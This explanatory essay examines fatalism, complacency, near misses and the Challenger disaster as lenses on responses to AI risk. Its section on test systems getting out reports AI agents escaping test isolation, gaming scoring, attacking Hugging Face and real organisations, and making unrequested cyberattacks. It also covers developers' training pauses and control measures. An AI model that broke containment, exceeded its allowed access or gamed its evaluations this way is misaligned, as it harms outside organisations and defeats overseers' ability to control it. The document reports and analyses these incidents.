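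OpenAI soon had to slow down on its own. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in August it found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It admitted "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent.

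On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which AI improves so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Karpf was unimpressed by the idea of the industry policing itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

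The governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Alberto concludes that a slowdown isn't going to happen.

That forecast has been right about governments but only partly right about companies. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though the company didn't announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its defences and set teams of AI agents to look for ways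 out. On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. The company told them it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Anthropic's delay in November is more interesting because no accident forced it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

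Anthropic could absorb the delay because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and was ahead of its competitors. The delay is consistent with its policy of pausing only when it has a lead, so it is little evidence of what the company would do if it were behind. The setback to the United States is also easy to exaggerate. Even if every American developer had stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States would have lost less than a quarter of a six-month lead.

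By early December 2026, two leading companies had each stopped training a model, at real expense, showing that a leading company can do so. But their pauses lasted weeks, each company decided for itself when to resume, and no government had required any of it. The broader claim that nobody can slow all the leading developers for long enough to matter remains untested. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law could ensure wide compliance.

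### When it is right to give up

Some actions really are futile, such as trying to recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Persisting with them is not a virtue, and the time is better spent on something else.

Someone who calls action futile should specify which action, who would take it and when. People can check a claim like "Our company can't prevent this by stopping alone next month", but "Nothing can be done" covers every action by everybody at any time, and hardly anyone has the evidence for that. People should also revise the narrower judgement as events change. For example, someone who thought in August that no company would delay a major model unless an accident forced it had a reason to reconsider in November.

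Even a correct low estimate of r doesn't always justify doing nothing, because some actions require very little time or money. In the worked example at the beginning, an action that cost 2 was worthwhile only if r was at least 0.08. If it cost 0.1 instead, an r of 0.004 would be enough. A letter to a legislator may have a tiny chance of making a difference and still be worth the fifteen minutes it takes.

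People who give up on one outcome can also keep pursuing other goals. Szumer describes how Scranton coped with his fear as an American soldier in Iraq by following a samurai manual's advice to live as though he were already dead. Every morning, after finishing the maintenance on his vehicle, he imagined being shot, burned or blown up, and told himself that only getting the others home mattered.

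## Imprudent complacency, or taking too little care

Imprudently complacent people usually do something about a risk, but less than the evidence calls for, because they underestimate how likely, large or near the harm is. Fatalists, by contrast, do nothing because nothing seems likely to help.

Suppose engineers in a riverside town estimate a 2 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $500 million of damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. A wall that prevented 80 per cent of the damage would cost $4 million a year and save $8 million. A mayor who puts the chance of a flood at 0.5 per cent thinks the wall would save only $2 million a year, and buys sandbags instead. A mayor who gets the chance right but expects only $100 million of damage thinks the wall would save $1.6 million a year. A third mayor accepts both estimates but thinks they apply to the river 20 years from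 now, and leaves the wall to a successor.

Complacency is imprudent when people take less care than the evidence warrants. If the engineers had found a 0.1 per cent chance of flooding, the wall would save $0.4 million a year, and a mayor who stuck to sandbags would be right.

### Nuclear war as a problem for later

People can rate a danger as very likely and still treat it as far off. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites two surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. Yet few Americans treat it as pressing. In the 1980s, researchers asked Americans why they hadn't named nuclear war as the country's most important danger. The most common explanation was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

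A small yearly risk encourages complacency. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, it is about 10 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over 50. In any given year war probably won't come, so something else seems more urgent. Rendall argues that catastrophe is therefore inevitable in the long run unless something changes. That condition matters, because if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18 per cent.

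He also cites an experiment in which people thought of one war as only twice as large as another, although the first had eight times the death toll. If the same pattern held for larger wars, a war that killed a thousand times as many people would seem only ten times as large.

People can neglect a risk without misjudging it. The present generation enjoys whatever safety nuclear deterrence brings, while later generations will probably suffer most of the harm if it fails. A person who understands this and leaves the problem to later generations is selfish rather than complacent.

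### Unrealistic optimism

For *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students how their own chances of various events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves 58 per cent less likely than their classmates to develop a drinking problem and 38 per cent less likely to have a heart attack before 40. Weinstein reasoned that if everybody had judged accurately, these differences should have averaged zero.

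In a second experiment, Weinstein had students list whatever made an event more or less likely to happen to them, then showed these lists to other students. The readers became less optimistic, though not completely realistic. One cause of the optimism seems to be that people think of their own reasons for being safe and forget that others have reasons too.

In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected that accurate people could produce results like Weinstein's. Suppose five people in 100 will get a disease, and all 100 know whether they will. Ninety-five correctly answer that their risk is 100 per cent below average. The other five have 20 times the average risk, but if the highest answer on the form is "five times the average", they can report only 400 per cent above average. The average answer is then 75 per cent below average, although nobody has made a mistake. Real students don't know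 what will happen to them, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but it is worst for rare events, which include most catastrophes.

The criticism makes Weinstein's numbers a poor measure of how optimistic people are, but there is other evidence of the optimism. For *When Every Relationship Is Above Average* (1993), Lynn Baker and Robert Emery asked marriage licence applicants about divorce. The typical applicant thought that about half of all couples divorce, but put their own chance at zero. A quirk of the answer form can't explain the zero, because no applicant has good evidence that they have no chance of divorcing.

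Optimism about one's own chances compared with other people's has limited relevance to extinction, because everyone would die. It is more relevant to organisations, each of which can believe that accidents happen to its less careful competitors.

### Smoke in the waiting room

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat a danger that has already begun as something ordinary. Bibb Latané and John Darley produced a clear example in 1968, when they let smoke through a vent into a small room where men were filling in questionnaires. Of the 24 men who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke within six minutes. Ten others each sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of those ten reported it.

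The students who overheard the seizure knew there was an emergency but wondered whose job it was to help. Most of the men who stayed in the smoky room had decided there wasn't one. They thought the smoke was steam or came from the air conditioning, and a couple thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully.

People often call a response imprudent afterwards, when they know that the danger was real. At least 70 per cent of survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 spoke to others before leaving, and writers on disasters cite this as an example of normalcy bias. But most alarms are false, and asking a colleague is a quick and easy way to find out what is happening. Asking becomes imprudent if the fire could reach people before they get an answer.

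### When luck looks like safety

A near miss should be the least harmful kind of warning, since it reveals a danger without the damage. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city is a near miss in this sense, but a disaster that a crew prevents through skill is not.

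In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Both the students and the NASA personnel made the mistake of rating the lucky manager similarly to the successful one, while the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ratings.

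In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures but left out a paragraph about near misses for one group. Participants who read about the near misses tended to choose the riskier course.

Some reassurance after a narrow escape is rational. Suppose you think a hazard causes disaster either 10 or 40 per cent of the time, and you consider the two rates equally likely. Your overall estimate of the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. After one escape, you should be 60 per cent confident in the lower rate, which reduces your estimate to 22 per cent. Participants, however, seem to have felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable, so they could have given the correct probability and still acted as though it were lower.

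Later experiments on hurricanes, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), found a similar gap. People who read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about earlier storms. Their appetite for risk was the same, but they had become more optimistic in general. Mentioning conspicuous damage from the earlier storm removed the effect. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the harmless kind of near miss "resilient", because people take it as proof that they can withstand the danger, and the kind with conspicuous damage "vulnerable", because people see how close the danger came.

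These were mostly decisions about imaginary storms, and the evidence from real storms is weaker. Dillon mentions a study of two hurricanes in 1996, which found that needless evacuations in South Carolina for the first had only a minor influence on people's decisions about the second. In Florida, researchers questioned 255 households before and after Hurricane Dorian turned away in 2019 and found that worry about flooding had fallen, but this would have happened anyway because the storm had gone.

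Managers can counteract the effect. Peter Madsen and colleagues studied NASA's record and found that the agency recognised near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project (reported by BYU News in *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). Employees notice what their managers reward, so talking about safety does little if managers promote people for keeping to the schedule.

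### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but it was about 2°C that morning, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape.

NASA had known since 1981 that gas sometimes eroded the rings. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, recounts in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the worst erosion on one earlier flight had gone a third of the way through the radius of a ring. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut much deeper, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge's designers didn't intend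 any crack, so it has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

The shuttle's main engines had a similar history. The rule for certifying their turbine blades originally required two samples to have run without failure for twice the permitted time. Civil aviation regulators count a crack as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA set the limit at a running time by which it had already seen a crack. Defenders of the new limit argued that only a complete break should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

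The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes a repeating cycle in which engineers found unexpected damage, formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, analysed it, and decided that it was acceptable. After the shuttle flew and came back, they treated the same amount of damage as normal, and only worse damage needed explaining.

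Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, and she rejects the popular story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. She also found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had themselves approved flights with eroded rings. But on the night before the launch, those engineers objected and wanted to wait for at least 12°C, the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

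The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, although better evidence was available. The presidential commission also looked at the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on four of the 21 launches at about 16°C or above and on all three colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage included all three cold launches would have been under 2 per cent.

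Lit Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* calls this the near miss fallacy and treats a final disaster as inevitable once people reason this way. But NASA could have grounded the shuttle and redesigned the joint after any of the earlier flights, as it did after the accident.

Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while management put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's rate, a shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. About one in 24 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). He thought that great care might bring the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000.

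He collected many of the engineers' opinions after the accident, when it was easier to give a gloomy estimate. That problem doesn't affect the evidence from the rocket failures or the shuttle's later record. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, the second being Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if management's figure had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been.

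Not everyone at NASA was complacent. Feynman praised the group that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team looked for faults like a suspicious customer, and treated each one it found as serious even though it had done no harm. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they rarely turned up any faults.

### What a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of losing a shuttle is f on every flight, and flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − f)²⁴. The highest value of f that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence makes this equal to 0.05:

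f = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

NASA's flight record couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 12 per cent per flight. To rule out a failure rate higher than management's estimate of one in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

The record slightly favoured the managers. By their estimate, 24 safe flights were almost certain, while the engineers' estimate gave a 79 per cent chance of them. Someone who initially thought each group equally likely to be right should have been 56 per cent confident in the managers after those flights. A loss on the 25th flight multiplies the odds in favour of the engineers' estimate over the managers' by a thousand.

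A safety record as long as the airlines', with tens of millions of flights a year, can justify low concern. But past flights are a good guide to the next one only if it is like them, and the space shuttle Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any shuttle launch before it.

A safe record is even less informative when the possible failure is human extinction. The Challenger disaster killed only the people on board, so investigators could learn from it. If a technology destroys humanity, nobody is left to record the failure, so anyone who looks back on a technology sees a record without such a failure, however dangerous the technology was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described this bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If a shuttle failure would have killed everyone, someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would still think so after 24 safe flights,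 because any surviving observer would have seen 24 safe flights whichever estimate was right.

Philosophers dispute whether the bias is this strong. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces 50 marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He couldn't have noticed his own death, but he would surely suspect that they had missed on purpose, so his survival still seems to be evidence. Even if we accept this and treat humanity's record like the shuttle's, that record proves little. The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war that ended humanity rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a constant risk above about 3.6 per cent a year.

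Events such as false alarms of a missile attack are better evidence, because people survive them whether or not the danger is large. People tend to find these events reassuring because they are near misses.

### Errors in forecasts about AI

Forecasters have often put particular AI achievements too far in the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects) whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

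The pattern has continued with the institute's current panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

One such error concerned a danger directly. In 2025, the institute asked specialists to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but when the institute's collaborators ran the test, an existing model already matched the virologists. By their own figures, the specialists should have put the risk five times as high, although answering questions about laboratory work is far from making a virus. They also thought safeguards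 could bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent, so those safeguards were needed sooner than they had expected.

The expected date for a fully general AI has moved later. Benjamin Todd reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032, so the expected wait was still roughly six years. Anyone who insisted in 2024 that the forecasters were too hasty could cite this as support.

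These results are compatible because they measure different things. Olympiad problems have definite answers. The Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The institute's panel uses another demanding standard, under which AI must outperform a leading professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June 2026, assuming such AI arrives this century, the panel's median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

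Underestimating progress doesn't show that someone underestimates the danger, either. The institute's check of its 2022 forecasts found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and how worried they were about human extinction. A forecaster isn't complacent merely for being wrong about the Olympiad. It would be complacent, however, for a planner to put off work on safeguards until 2045 because the median date is 2050, since half of the probability falls before then.

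### When the test systems got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The research group METR, which reported this in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

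OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Both the barrier and OpenAI's means of detecting its failure had therefore failed.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so Anthropic either found out late or disclosed it late. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

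Both companies admitted that their models could do harm and were running the tests for that reason, but they wrongly assumed that the isolation worked. That assumption may have been reasonable with weaker models, which wouldn't have found a gap or known how to use one, but a barrier that holds against weak models may not hold against stronger ones. Tests by British government researchers give some idea of how fast this can change. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so these rates don't predict what customers would see.

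The developers responded more firmly than NASA did to its eroded O-rings. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused some training and increased its monitoring. In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits.

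Another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its controls. OpenAI caught this one and stopped the training run. The facts are consistent with better detection, which had previously taken a week or more and this time happened during the run, but also with the company having repaired the last gap without looking hard enough for the next. A more useful test will be whether the companies treat a small escape in 2027 as seriously as the first, after they have had several and none has caused a disaster.

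### Building what one fears

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at about 20 per cent. In 2023 he both signed a letter calling for a pause in training powerful models and founded xAI. For comparison, aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner has about a one in a billion chance of happening per hour of flight.

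Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 25 per cent isn't underestimating it. The usual defence of carrying on is that one developer stopping would hardly reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders, because they need advanced models to study the dangers and because leaders have more influence over laws and over what other companies do. There is some evidence that leaders influence other companies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within about eight months. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators in 2026.

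A careful developer that joins the race also adds to the competition. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if it stays out. If it joins, it has one chance in three of leading, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if it leads and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Joining therefore reduces the overall chance to 25 per cent. But if another strong competitor makes everyone hurry and raises both chances of catastrophe by a fifth, the overall chance returns to 30 per cent. Nobody has measured the effect of hurry well enough to say whether real companies reduce the risk by joining.

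Each developer also has to judge its own carefulness, and may well be unrealistically optimistic about it. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI safely. Several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to both OpenAI and Google. These developers can't all be the most careful. They also stand to make a fortune if the argument for taking part is right, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than their word. Their intentions can also change under pressure, as when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

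Even if the argument is sound, it excuses a developer only from stopping alone. A company that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent should still be eager to buy any other precaution that works. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion, would lose all of that in a catastrophe, and can spend $1 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth, from 25 per cent to 24.75 per cent. The measure would reduce the company's own expected losses by $2.5 billion, before counting any lives. If the company refuses, it is acting as though the risk were below 10 per cent. It may lack the cash or doubt that the measure works, but then it should be able to say so.

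Outside assessments suggest that precautions have lagged behind the stated risks. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute graded leading AI companies, and none got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so companies may dispute its standards. The grades also predate the changes of 2026.

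Feynman thought the worst effect of NASA's optimism was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of them, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, died on Challenger. AI developers who publish a 20 or 25 per cent chance of catastrophe are more open about the risk than NASA's managers were. But McAuliffe had applied for her seat, while most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have never agreed to the risk.

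## Whether real responses to AI warnings fall into four kinds

A developer who publicly estimates a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and keeps building may think that the benefits justify the risk. That view fits none of the four stances, which are mistakes about p, L, r and s, not about C, the cost of acting. Other researchers have classified responses to warnings in different ways, and some have asked people for their reasons. Their work gives some idea of how much the four stances leave out.

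### Arguments for delay

The most similar classification comes from climate policy. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) listed 12 arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. They drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. They grouped the arguments by the question that a person making each one would answer with "no".

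| Question | Example of an argument | Nearest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Other countries emit more than we do | Laissez-faire |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Electric planes will soon be here | Imprudent complacency |
| Is action desirable, given the costs? | Climate protection must not endanger jobs | None |
| Can we still limit climate change? | The catastrophe is coming and we can't prevent it | Fatalism |

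Denial has no row because the list covers only arguments that assume climate change is real. Lamb and his colleagues classify arguments rather than the people who make them. They acknowledge that someone may use these arguments in good faith, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

Laissez-faire only loosely matches the first row. One of their examples is the British politician Nigel Farage, who couldn't see why a country that produced 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide should close its smelters and steelworks. His complaint is about fairness and how little one country can achieve alone. He could make that complaint without expecting any other country to step in.

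People who want more action can also cause delay. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) gives three ways they do this: rejecting small steps because only a transformation will do, dismissing emissions targets as mere talk, and concentrating on adaptation. He points out that small cuts are worth making early because greenhouse gases stay in the air a long time. A campaigner who opposed a duty to report AI incidents on the grounds that only a worldwide ban would be enough might be making the same mistake. She takes the danger seriously and wants people to act, so none of the four stances describes her.

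Pflieger and De Pryck objected in 2023 that an argument's meaning depends on who makes it. Praise for new technology may be an excuse coming from an oil producer that wants to keep drilling, but not from a country that is cutting its emissions. They also worried that people could use a label as broad as "delay" to dismiss anybody who raises social justice. In *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay*, Lamb accepts the point about context, writing that an appeal to social justice means something different coming from an oil executive than from a community leader. Whether "the regulators will handle it" is an excuse also depends on who says it.

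### Sorting people by worldview

Cultural theory sorts people by the kind of society they prefer. The anthropologist Mary Douglas developed it, and in 1982 she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied it to disputes about risk. Its two dimensions are how closely people belong to a group and how much rules and rank restrict their choices.

Hierarchists have close ties to a group and accept its ranks, and they trust experts and officials to keep risks within limits. Egalitarians also have close ties to a group but dislike rank. They see nature as fragile and distrust large companies. Individualists want neither close group ties nor rank, and expect markets and ingenuity to deal with whatever happens. Fatalists live under rules made by a group they don't belong to, and think that what happens to them is mostly luck.

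Only the fatalists have an obvious counterpart among the four stances. Hierarchists and individualists could both take the laissez-faire view, but hierarchists would leave the danger to a regulator and individualists to the market. The theory also offers an explanation of why the same person fears one danger but not another. For instance, an egalitarian may worry about nuclear power but not crime, while a hierarchist may do the reverse. The four stances describe how a person responds to a single danger and don't predict how that person will respond to another.

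Surveys have given the theory weak support. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found in the 1990s that people's worldviews usually explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in how risky they thought things were. In 1998 Claire Marris and two colleagues reported giving a questionnaire to 129 residents of Norwich, in England. They could place only 32 per cent of them clearly in one of the four types, because the rest agreed with several worldviews or with none. The correlations were very low, although they followed the pattern the theory predicts. Defenders can reply that a general outlook differs greatly from an opinion about a particular hazard, so we shouldn't expect a high correlation. But if about two-thirds of the respondents didn't clearly fit one of the types that anthropologists had worked on for decades, we should expect trouble sorting people into the four stances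 too.

### Lists of replies to AI warnings

In Stuart Russell's account, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a technical audience first hearing about the danger from AI raises three kinds of objection. Denial is the claim that the problem can't be real. Deflection is the claim that the problem is real but we shouldn't try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. An instant solution is a quick fix, such as keeping the AI in a box.

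Calling the problem unsolvable is fatalism, but the other two kinds of deflection fit none of the four stances. Proposing an instant solution is close to complacency, but the mistake is about r, as with the weak climate remedies that Hoexter criticised. Russell is also describing first reactions, and an engineer who suggests putting the AI in a box may drop the idea after five minutes of discussion.

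In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts 35 objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Most of the categories are topics, so one category can contain arguments that express different stances. "Too far" and "Something else is more important" are both under priorities, but only the first is about how near the danger is. The miscellaneous category includes the claims that the problem is so easy it will solve itself and that regulation will prevent it, which are both clear examples of laissez-faire. The bias category is odd because it labels a motive, yet it includes the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, which a survey can check whatever the speaker's motive.

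The ethical objections are the hardest to fit into the four stances. Someone who says "Let the smarter beings win" may accept every estimate of the probability that AI will replace humanity and disagree only about whether that would be a loss. Someone who says "Let's gamble", another objection on the list, accepts that it would be a loss but would take the chance anyway.

In *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2, 2023), the futurist David Wood sorted the reactions he had seen to warnings about AI into denial, sabotage, trust and hustle. Trust resembles laissez-faire, except that people may trust the AI itself. Wood's example is Ben Goertzel, the founder of an AI company, who hopes that people will create compassionate machines and do good work with them. Sabotage covers attempts to stop AI development everywhere, from destroying data centres to paying researchers to lie on a beach instead of working.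 Wood uses "hustle" to mean urgent work on safety research and on forms of monitoring that don't require a world dictatorship.

The list is partly meant to recruit readers, since Wood invites them to join "camp hustle". It has no category for fatalists, though he warns against despair. But it includes people who act on a warning, and allows for them acting badly. A classification of reasons for inaction would leave out someone who estimates the danger accurately but blows up a data centre.

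A person's prediction about AI doesn't determine their stance toward its dangers. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, divides experts' expectations into dominance (whoever first builds superintelligent AI will overpower everyone else), extinction (humanity will lose control of it) and replacement (AI will take over much human work without overturning the world order). The first two doctrines are largely alike on how fast AI will advance but differ on whether anyone can control the result. A person who expects extinction may campaign, despair or change the subject. Someone who expects dominance has a reason to race to build it first, which is another response to danger that the four stances leave out.

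### Why some Americans rejected a warning

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) provides the best evidence on ordinary people's reasons. The Center for AI Safety had published the statement earlier that year, signed by the heads of the leading laboratories. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new respondents online, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with one explanation able to count under several. The last column of the table shows which of the four stances each theme would belong to, assuming that the person had no good grounds for it.

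| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Nearest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | None |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Denial |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Imprudent complacency |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Denial or laissez-faire |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | Denial |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Denial |

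The most common reason therefore fits none of the four kinds. The statement's wording probably encouraged it, because comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war prompted people to reply that those were worse. Many did, and others mentioned climate change. The sample also wasn't representative of the country, and the reasons people give may not be their real ones.

Fatalism has no row, but this is weak evidence that it is rare. A fatalist can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority and still think it hopeless, and someone with a laissez-faire attitude can agree but assume that the government is dealing with it. Rethink Priorities didn't formally analyse the comments of people who agreed, so it could have missed most of the fatalism and laissez-faire in its sample.

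"Other problems matter more" is a claim about C. In the worked example at the beginning, acting cost 2 and brought a benefit of 5. Suppose a government has only 2 to spend and could bring a benefit of 8 by spending it on malaria. It should spend the money on malaria, even if its estimates about AI stay the same. The reply no longer justifies inaction on AI if the government can afford both, or if the money saved on AI would not go to malaria anyway. One version of the reply is that talk of long-term risks distracts people from present harms, which researchers can test.

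"The benefits are worth the risk" also raises C. In the same example, if precautions would delay medical advances worth 4, C rises from 2 to 6, which is more than the benefit of 5. This can be a sound argument, and people have made it for vaccines and aircraft. Its weakness for AI is that a delay would only postpone most of the benefits, while a catastrophe would end them. Some respondents who mentioned benefits accepted that AI needs controls, and others just disliked the pessimism, so not all of them were making this argument. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, 48 per cent of respondents leaned towards thinking AI would do more good than harm, so evidently many people who believe in the benefits don't treat them as a reason to reject the warning.

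Both answers can be as careless as any of the four stances if the person giving them has no idea what the precautions would cost or what else the money would buy. A classification of mistakes about risk should include mistakes about C, the cost of precautions.

### What AI experts disagree about

Experts may give different reasons from the public. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements Field had drawn from interviews in which researchers responded to arguments about AI risk.

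Forty-two per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 per cent said that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Thirty-five per cent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

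Field found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, and in the other it is an agent that they can't. The four stances would suggest more than two clusters, but the survey couldn't have detected fatalism or laissez-faire because none of its nine statements was about whether anything could be done or whether others would deal with the danger.

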